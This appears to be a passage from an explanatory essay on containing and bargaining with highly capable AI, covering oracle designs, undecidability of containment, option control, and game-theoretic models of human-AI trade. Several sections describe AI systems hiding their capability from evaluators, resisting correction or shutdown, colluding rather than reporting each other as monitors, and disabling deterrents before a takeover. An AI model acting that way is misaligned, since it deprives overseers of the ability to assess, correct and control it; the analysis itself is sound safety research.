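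### Choosing from a short list

A low-bandwidth oracle has to pick its answer from a list that people have written. If the list has n answers, the choice carries at most log₂ n bits. People can read a list of 32 answers in advance and remove any that look dangerous, but they can't do this for every possible one-page report.

A short list also limits how much harm the oracle's choice can do. Suppose the list has n answers, and one picked at random would lead to disaster with probability δ. Even if the oracle picks the most dangerous answer, the risk is at most nδ, which it reaches when all the danger lies in that answer. Each extra bit doubles the length of the list, and so doubles this limit.

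| Answers on the list | Bits | Highest possible risk if a random answer has a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 in a million |
| 32 | 5 | 32 in a million |
| 1,024 | 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | Certain disaster |

This limit holds however capable the oracle is, but it depends on what people do with the answer. If they ask whether an unsafe plan is safe and carry it out when the answer is "yes", a random answer leads to disaster half the time. The oracle can make disaster certain with a single bit, by answering "yes".

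The bits also add up over time. One yes-or-no answer a day for a year comes to 365 bits, enough for about 45 characters of text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore reward the oracle for each answer separately, so that it has no reason to plan across several. In their example, a question has 1,024 possible answers (10 bits), but people trust only messages of up to 5 bits, so two oracles could each supply half of the answer. This is safe if people can check the first half and reward the first oracle before they consult the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the two oracles could combine their halves into a dangerous message.

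The design works best for questions whose answer doesn't change when people hear it, such as which of 32 alloys conducts electricity best. It works badly for predicting which company's shares will rise, because investors may make the prediction come true by buying the shares the oracle names.

People can reward an oracle for a good answer without knowing the right answer in advance or defining it exactly. To choose a research project to fund, for example, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. The oracle's reward then depends on how much better its choice turns out, which people can judge subjectively. But an oracle rewarded for pleasing the judges may pick the project that will impress them most.

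### An answer scored only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It removes the oracle's reason to manipulate its readers:

1. The engineers ask about something they can measure later, such as the highest demand for electricity next month, and the oracle answers.
2. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, a random device hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
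3. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the engineers read the answer.

The oracle must answer without knowing whether anyone will read it. Let F be the true figure, o the oracle's answer and E the event that the answer stays hidden. If the reward is minus the squared error, the oracle's expected reward is

−P(E) × E[(F − o)² | E].

It does best by setting o to the average value of F in the cases where nobody reads the answer. Suppose that in those cases demand is equally likely to be 60 or 70 gigawatts. The average squared error is 25 for an answer of 65 and 50 for an answer of 60 or 70. The probability of hiding the answer only scales the reward, so the best answer stays the same even if that probability is very small.

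Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned to predict profits perfectly when nobody saw its answers, but its public predictions stayed wrong.

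An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. It would also have had a reason to choose predictions that come true because people believe them. The counterfactual oracle has no such reason because, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains, its reward does not depend on what happens in the actual world, where people read the answer.

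This makes the design well suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can act on to keep them from coming true. If the engineers ask which power line is most likely to fail, the oracle names the line most likely to fail if nobody reads its answer, and they can repair it. An oracle scored after the repair would lose reward for giving a useful warning.

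The drawback is that the engineers sometimes have to go without an answer. They can't ask a second oracle, because the first might expect this and predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. They also need an outcome that an automatic system can measure and that the oracle can't tamper with. For example, to learn whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test it in the cases where the answer stays hidden. A commenter on *The germ of an idea*, an online post, argued that the more an oracle benefits the world, the less useful its predictions about a world without its answers become.

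The counterfactual design also works only if the oracle has no goal except its reward. If training has given it another goal, it may write a manipulative answer, since people will read it in 99 per cent of cases. Making such an oracle choose from a short list of answers still limits what it can do with a single answer.

### Why no procedure can recognise every harmful program

The engineers might prefer to let the system do anything that a checker predicts will be harmless. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), later published in a journal in 2021, the researchers proved that no checker can make this prediction correctly for every program. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish. It goes as follows:

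1. Suppose there is a checker that always gives a verdict and is always right about whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T finishes. If T runs forever, the harmful part never starts.
4. Give the new program to the checker. A verdict of "harmful" means that T finishes, and a verdict of "harmless" means that it doesn't.
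5. The checker can therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the checker can't exist.

Turing's result follows from a similar trick. If a procedure could always determine whether a program finishes, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, which makes the prediction wrong.

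Alfonseca and colleagues apply the proof to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program on any input. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that is hard to judge. It checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens a safe if it finds a number that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody had proved or refuted it when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A million steps without incident don't show that the safe will stay shut. Anyone who watches for long enough can confirm every violation of a rule against opening the safe, but no method can confirm that every safe program is safe. If the rule is that a program must eventually answer every request, no method can reliably confirm either violations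 or compliance.

In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) considered a checker that uses an AI model to suggest possible attacks on a program and tests each one. A better model finds more of the attacks that exist, but if the checker has to stop after some number of attempts, infinitely many unsafe programs will still have attacks that it misses.

### What the proof leaves possible

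The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but as Kang and Kim point out, it still allows for a proof that a particular program is safe. Such a proof depends on its assumptions, but people can choose to build programs that are easy to prove things about.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment is with busy beavers, very simple machines that write as many symbols as any machine of their size can before stopping. No procedure can recognise busy beavers of every size, though people can sometimes solve particular cases. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best machine found so far with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The effort needed for such tiny machines suggests that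 examining an arbitrary AI system after it is built would be far harder.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always finishes. In principle, people could test it on every possible input, but as with Bob's search for an interpreter, even 100 bits allow too many possibilities to try. Checking each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless default takes less work. This still adds computing time and loses some useful answers, and somebody has to define what is unacceptable. If the network runs in a loop, as in an AI agent, it may also need a step limit to ensure that it stops.

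A time limit makes every rule checkable in principle, because the checker can run the program in isolation until time is up. However, Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole time limit on some programs. Checking a program meant to run the grid for ten years could take almost ten years' worth of computing.

The engineers can avoid running harmful programs by refusing any program they can't prove safe. Suppose the AI system writes 100 programs, of which 90 are harmless, and the engineers can prove that 60 are harmless. If they run only those 60, they block all ten harmful programs but also refuse 30 harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if people can block it when it would do harm and allow it otherwise. The theorem shows that nobody can always do both, so engineers who never let a harmful program through must sometimes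 refuse a harmless one.

A gatekeeper that demands proof also blocks harmless programs that are too hard to judge. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases were mostly ones that someone had designed to be hard. A much more capable agent could design such programs deliberately, but it would lose most of the benefit of doing so because the gatekeeper wouldn't let them run.

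Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence restricted to checkable programs would be of little use. To help with epidemics or climate change, it would need powerful sensors and information about the whole state of the world, and existing verification methods can't handle that. This objection is much weaker for narrower work. A system that only writes mathematical proofs could be very useful without any sensors. The objection is stronger for a system that runs a country's power grid, and its engineers would also need a precise definition of harm, which the theorem assumes they already have.

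### Limiting an agent's options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats restriction as part of what he calls option control. In his framework, an agent goes rogue when it prefers its best way of seizing power to its best way of cooperating. People can change this preference by making attempts to seize power less likely to succeed or by making cooperation more attractive.

A restriction can help even if it isn't perfect. Suppose an agent values successful rebellion at 100, failed rebellion at 0 and cooperation at 60. It will rebel if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If a restriction lowers this chance from 90 to 50 per cent, rebellion could still succeed, but cooperation becomes the better choice. If the agent valued cooperation at only 10, it would rebel despite the same restriction.

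Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty is that a much more capable agent may have strategies that people could not have invented, some of which they may be unable to recognise even while the agent is carrying them out. Such an agent could find a way around a barrier that its guards believed was complete. The guards may fail even if they are as skilled as the agent. Carlsmith imagines one expert robber protecting a painting in a museum and another trying to steal it. The first could think of any single method the second might use, but there may be far too many to block.

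People can limit an agent's options by limiting its abilities or its surroundings. A system that knows nothing about computer security is less likely to break into the power grid's controls, but it is also less useful for defending them. Limiting abilities can't solve the problem for a superintelligence, which by definition is far better than people at every intellectual task and so has all the relevant abilities, though how much better it is can still matter. Limiting its surroundings could work in principle, but Carlsmith expects people to need superhuman help to find and close all the ways out.

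Stopping an agent is useful only if there is something safe to do instead. Carlsmith gives the example of an army whose AI systems start to rebel during a war. Its commanders may still be able to switch the systems off, but the enemy could then invade.

### Whether only a superintelligence could restrain another

The need for superhuman help suggests the stronger hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent could restrain another. The main argument is that the restrained agent can keep looking for new ways out, and only an opponent of similar ability could anticipate its plans and keep up with it. A fixed barrier reflects what its designers knew when they built it, and human guards may be too slow to respond once the agent finds a weakness.

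But the help may not have to come from an agent of the same kind. Carlsmith suggests that many weaker or more specialised AI systems could provide it together. A program that searches software for flaws could be superhuman at this one task without plans of its own. Some defences have a large enough advantage that the attacker's intelligence hardly matters. For example, a small proof checker can reject a false proof written by a far more capable agent, and an oracle that can only choose between two listed answers can't send any other answer.

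These counterexamples are most convincing when the agent's contact with the world is narrow. An agent that runs a power grid, deals with thousands of people and writes software for other machines has far more ways to act, and people can't reduce all of them to a formal check or a short list. For agents like this, the hypothesis is plausible but unproven.

If this is true, people would need several superintelligent agents to keep each other in check. No single agent could take control as long as the others opposed it, but together they could overpower the people they were supposed to protect. Safety would depend on whether enough of the agents had good goals, or whether people could stop them from working together, which would be hard if the agents communicated in ways people couldn't follow.

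As with reviewers who make the same mistakes, adding agents helps little if they are all likely to rebel in the same circumstances, as copies of one model might. People could lose control even if the agents had no common plan, because each might take power in its own area at about the same time.

Carlsmith thinks relying on untrusted AI systems to restrain a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, because those systems may have superhuman ways of cooperating with it. He is more optimistic about restricting earlier systems, which have fewer strategies that people can't recognise. People could use these systems to learn how to give later ones safe goals, and then use the systems they trust to restrict stronger ones. He argues that this research needs to succeed well before anyone builds a superintelligence, because by then restrictions designed by people alone are unlikely to be enough.

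## Bargaining power and leverage when one side is far stronger

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), argued that justice arises only from its usefulness to society. In a paragraph that Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls controversial, Hume imagines rational creatures living among people, but so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He wrote that the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people. According to *Hume on Resentment*, such creatures could obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their position, but they would have no part in the conventions that create rights, because Hume thought that a society requires some degree of equality.

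Hume considered a case in which people are the stronger side. If AI systems became far more capable than people, the positions would be reversed, and on Hume's view people could count only on the AI systems' kindness.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from the bargains that rational, self-interested people would make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of theory holds that reason requires people to keep to the terms where agreement is "both possible and beneficial". A party with nothing to offer falls outside the agreement. Gauthier protects those inside it with a rule that nobody may gain from dealing with others by leaving them worse off than they would have been in that person's absence (Lehning 1990, *Right constraints?*). He also assumes that people are equally good at bargaining, even if their other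 talents differ. Lehning considers this assumption ad hoc, and it would be plainly false of people bargaining with a much more capable AI system.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Many writers hope that people won't have to rely on an AI system's kindness. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that having laws that all parties accept matters more than sharing values, and that people could live on income from what they own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that trade would then give both sides a reason to stay peaceful.

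In their model, humans and AI systems can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side for good, which for humans includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

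Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates this situation, because the owner of an AI with unwanted goals is allowed to delete it and the state will help.

A law against deleting AI systems would not reliably solve the problem. If a one-sided attack were worth 5,000, people could keep the AI working for them, guarantee it a payoff of 1,500, and keep 3,500 for themselves. The AI would prefer this to a fight, which would give it 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no guarantee would work. Any guarantee above 1,000 would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone, and if they left it alone, it could attack them. People also give up part of their own payoff to honor a guarantee, so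 the AI has reason to expect that they will withdraw it.

A contract benefits both sides. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side gains 3 units. An attack would end the relationship, but the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 such exchanges each has gained more than 5,000. Courts can enforce each small contract, but they couldn't enforce one large contract not to attack, because the winner of the war would control the courts.

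This result holds only if both sides are very patient. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than an attack worth 5,000. Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

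Trade can benefit even an agent that does everything better than people. Suppose an AI system can produce 1,000 units of research in an hour or maintain 100 machines, while a person can maintain one machine. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each machine it maintains, so it gains if a person will do the work in exchange for anything less than that. But the person needs energy and land. If the AI could use the resources that support an hour of human work to produce 20 units of research, it would gain more by taking them. The economics writer Noah Smith, who expects well-paid jobs for people to survive, makes an exception for this case, and Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge it.

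Their proposal is meant for AI systems of moderate power, and they concede that it would fail with one that could overpower humanity with almost no losses or risk. With weaker systems, they argue, the destruction caused by fighting leaves room for a bargain. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting and would prefer any peace that gave it more. The same reasoning leaves people with much less when the AI is far stronger. If the AI would win 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, both sides would still prefer peace, but only on terms that gave people between about 1 and 2 per cent.

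### What each side has if talks fail

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each side would have if negotiations failed. Neither side will accept less, but the weaker side may get little more. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that people's disagreement point may be far below what they had before AI.

Suppose a country's old electricity grid met 90 per cent of demand, and the AI system that replaced it meets all of it. Ten years later the old control rooms are gone, and without the system the grid would meet only 40 per cent. If the system then demanded half of the power for its own purposes, the country would have more power if it accepted than if it refused, but less than the old grid supplied. Gauthier's rule would forbid this bargain because it compares people's position with what they would have had if the AI had never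 existed. But he treats the rule as a starting point for bargaining, and a selfish agent with enough power has no reason to accept that starting point.

Mohseni's model shows when people stay better off than before AI. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. A share x gives people a benefit of 1 − e^(−sx), where e is about 2.718 and s measures how much people can do with the resources. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their benefit, b, was 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, s is 10, and a share of 0.1 gives them the same benefit as before. The examples below use 0.1 as the share people need.

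The outcome depends mainly on the following:

- The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people.
- The cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails is also a fraction of its full output. This cost and the AI's dependence on people make up their leverage.
- The cost of conflict for people is the fraction of their old benefit that they would lose if bargaining failed.
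- The AI's care for people is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to their benefit. The rest of the weight goes to its own output.

### Why being useful is not enough

Suppose first that the AI cares nothing for people and that they can't hurt it. Let k be its capability, meaning its output per unit of resources. If it cooperates and gives people a share x, it produces k(1 − x). Without them, it produces kθ. It gains from cooperating only if

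x < 1 − θ.

An AI that is 50 per cent independent would give people up to half of the resources to keep their help. At 95 per cent it would give them at most 5 per cent, which is less than the 10 per cent they need to stay as well off as before. Trade can therefore keep them that well off only while the AI's independence is below 90 per cent. This limit doesn't depend on the AI's capability, so a more capable AI is no worse a trading partner unless it also needs people less. Mohseni assumes that it will need them less, because AI could come to do all human work while robots run the supply chain for computer chips. If new tasks for people kept appearing, the AI might always depend on them.

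An AI that needs people may still give them little. A powerful bargainer offers only enough to keep them working or enough to match what they would get if talks failed (their disagreement point), whichever is greater. Suppose a share of 0.05 keeps people working, and they would lose half of their old benefit if talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power then leaves them with a benefit of about 0.39, compared with 0.632 before AI, even if it can produce nothing without them.

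In one of Mohseni's scenarios, the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, and people need a third of the resources. A deal that gives them this share remains possible until the AI is 67 per cent independent, but people stop getting one at about 34 per cent. The timing depends on numbers Mohseni chose for illustration.

If several AI systems compete to work with people, the human share rises, but never above 1 − θ. Competition among people lowers it, because when several groups can supply what the AI needs, it deals with whichever accepts the least, and each group ends up with only its disagreement point. Leverage therefore comes from controlling something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a group making up 5 per cent of the population controls such an input and stays above its old standard without any care from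 the AI until the AI is 92 per cent independent. Everyone else needs the AI's care to be 0.81 when the AI is only 50 per cent independent, because Mohseni assumes that they bargain less well and would lose more in a conflict.

As an AI comes to depend less on people, threats can make up for some of the leverage they lose. If people can destroy a fraction c of the AI's full output, the most it would give them rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + c. Against a fully independent AI, people who need a tenth of the resources must be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output. Being able to destroy 20 units is enough when the AI's full output is 100, but not when it is 1,000, because 20 units is then only 2 per cent of the output.

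Salib and Goldstein suggest people might build a system that automatically destroys resources the AI wants if it takes over. They compare it to a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders were dead. An AI planning a takeover would have a strong reason to disable such a system first. The system could also go off by accident. If threats were all that kept the AI cooperating, it would be better off without people.

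### How much care would be enough

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't threaten it, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Let a be the weight it gives to their benefit and 1 − a the weight it gives to its own output. Giving people the share x that they need costs the AI kx in output and gives them the benefit b. It prefers this to giving them nothing only if ab is greater than (1 − a)kx, which means that

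a > kx/(kx + b).

With x = 0.1 and b = 0.632, the AI's care must be above 0.61 if its capability is 10, above 0.94 if it is 100 and above 0.99 if it is 1,000. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the first two figures rise to 0.73 and 0.96. The exact figures mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure the AI's output and people's benefit, but in any fixed units the required care rises towards 1 as capability grows.

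The rise depends on the AI having goals that are never satisfied, so that extra resources become more valuable to it as its capability grows. Mohseni tested thousands of combinations of values. When the AI was very independent, bargained strongly and could do people great harm, the median requirement was 0.98 if the value of resources grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't.

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If its goals are limited and people want only goods and services, it can give them what they want using few resources. Mohseni agrees, but replies that people may also want to be able to correct the AI. An AI that values its goal will resist correction unless it cares about people, and effective correction gives it more reason to resist. If people care as much about control as about consumption, and the AI can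 achieve its goal completely, its care for them must be at least 0.17 when they would use full control to correct it 10 per cent of the time, and at least 0.64 when they would correct it 90 per cent of the time. These figures don't rise with capability, so limited goals would make the problem easier but wouldn't remove it.

An AI might also leave people alone because it can get everything it wants elsewhere. People would then keep their standard of living without any deal. But an AI with unlimited goals would still want the land, energy and materials that people use, and it could make people poorer just by outbidding them. Economic growth offers limited safety for a similar reason. It may reduce the share of resources people need to a tiny fraction, but an AI that is indifferent to them has no reason to give up even that.

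### Promises that a growing power cannot keep

A weaker party could try to get a promise of good treatment before it loses its leverage. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why such promises often fail. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will be able to demand better ones later. The declining side may therefore attack while it still has a chance of winning.

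In Mohseni's version, people can halt the development of more capable AI instead of going to war. Suppose halting gives people 60 and the AI 40. Continuing would create 1,000, of which the AI could promise people 100. Both sides would gain from this deal. But if everyone knows that the AI will later be strong enough to leave people with only 20, people will halt development. The AI may be sincere when it makes the promise, but that doesn't help if nothing will enforce it later.

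Wasteful halts to development can become more common when an AI cares moderately about people. In one calculation, Mohseni found that people halted development wastefully in 65 per cent of possible later situations if the AI cared nothing for them. When its level of care was 0.8, the figure rose to 86 per cent, because a kinder AI gives people better terms today and so leaves them with more to lose. The figure fell to 43 per cent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

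### Deals made while people still have leverage

In Mohseni's model, a way to bind the AI to future terms would prevent all wasteful halts. Mohseni recommends building such commitment devices while people can still halt AI development, because any deal reflects each side's bargaining power when it is made. But a device has to bind an agent that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it.

Salib and Goldstein propose that courts recognise an AI's contracts and property only as long as it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous to people. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking the rules, unlike an AI without rights. They also suggest that people could increase their own capabilities to keep up.

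Trade could still make an AI rich enough to stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk because, in their model, an AI of moderate power would attack at once if it had no rights, so granting rights can only delay or prevent the conflict. This argument depends on the assumption that conflict is practically certain without rights. If people could control the AI without giving it rights, letting it build up wealth would add to the danger.

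The deals also need an enforcer. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts, and to write, interpret and enforce the law. They could then reshape legal rules, and a stronger agent might escape a promise by changing what it means. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, only another AI or a constraint inside the agent could enforce the law. People would then depend on the other AI caring about them, or on having built the constraint correctly. Hanson's hope for law without shared values would therefore still require some AI to have the right values.

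Deals with an AI are also difficult because the system that agrees to one may not be the system that has to honour it. In Mohseni's model, the same AI is present before and after it becomes powerful, but real developers keep replacing their systems. A deal would have to bind successors that don't yet exist and may have different goals.

### Why a capable agent might hide its ability

People who plan to halt AI development at the right moment need to know how capable the AI has become. But if they will halt any AI they find highly capable, every capable AI that wants to continue has a reason to appear weak. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the AI, and evaluators would detect the deception 30 per cent of the time. Hiding its ability then has an expected value of 70, so the AI will hide it as long as the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 70.

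Mohseni proved that, under these conditions, capable AI systems with good and bad goals both hide their ability. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system is weak, and catching a system hiding its ability doesn't show that its goals are bad. The proof assumes that highly capable systems are rare enough that people let systems that seem weak keep running. It also assumes that a system with good goals wants to avoid being halted, which wouldn't be true of one that ranked deference to people above its task.

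Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt a system on capability alone. If a well-behaved system could expect to keep running after showing what it can do, it would have less reason to hide its abilities. People would then have to judge its goals, which are hard to infer from tests.

### Keeping selfish versions from taking over

Even if the first powerful AI systems cared about people, later versions might not. Developers copy and modify AI systems, and a version that keeps more resources for itself may spread faster. Suppose a caring version leaves people 10 per cent of its resources and a selfish one leaves them nothing. The selfish version has an advantage unless sanctions, from fines to retirement by its developer, take at least 10 per cent of its resources on average. If monitors take half of a selfish version's resources whenever they catch it, they must catch it at least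 20 per cent of the time to remove that advantage.

AI systems might serve as the monitors, and selfish ones presumably wouldn't report each other. Suppose a population of only caring systems would detect a selfish version 80 per cent of the time, and a detected version again loses half of its resources. In Mohseni's model, selfish versions then die out if they start below 75 per cent of the population and take over if they start above it. If that detection rate is only 25 per cent, the tipping point falls to 20 per cent. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

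One caring AI wouldn't be enough to protect people in the long run. Each caring AI benefits when another provides for people, so each has a reason to leave the providing to others, and those that give the most grow the slowest. Mohseni proved that if AI systems grow in proportion to what they keep, a single system that cares too little is enough to bring people's share down to the level they need or below it. These results assume that nothing else decides which systems spread. Developers and customers who chose systems for their care could give the more caring ones the advantage, as breeders do when they favour tame animals.

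### Mitochondria, domestic animals and horses

Biology has some apparent counterexamples, in which very unequal partners have stayed together for a long time. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells. Most of their genes have since moved to the host's nucleus, so the host controls the mitochondria. They have lasted because nearly all hosts still need them. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, acquired another way to do an essential job its mitochondria had done, and then lost them.

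Salib and Goldstein compare trade with AI to the relationship between large predatory fish and the small cleaner fish that eat debris from the predators' mouths. The cleaners can enter safely because the predators benefit from leaving them alive. The comparison supports the idea that trade gives the stronger side a reason to keep the peace, but only while that side still needs the service.

Horses show what can happen to a weaker party when the stronger one no longer needs it. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. They had been useful, but they had no way to turn that into a lasting claim on their owners. People still keep some horses because they enjoy them, which is closer to care than to trade.

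Domestic animals have survived in enormous numbers, but people decide where they live, whether they breed and when they die. Domestication might keep the human species alive under a much more capable AI, but it would not give people the position that supporters of trade and law hope for.

These comparisons are least reliable for predicting what people will do. Unlike horses, people can own property, form alliances and foresee being replaced, and they still control the chips and electricity that AI systems run on. This leverage could help them secure better terms than horses did, provided they use it before AI systems can operate without them.
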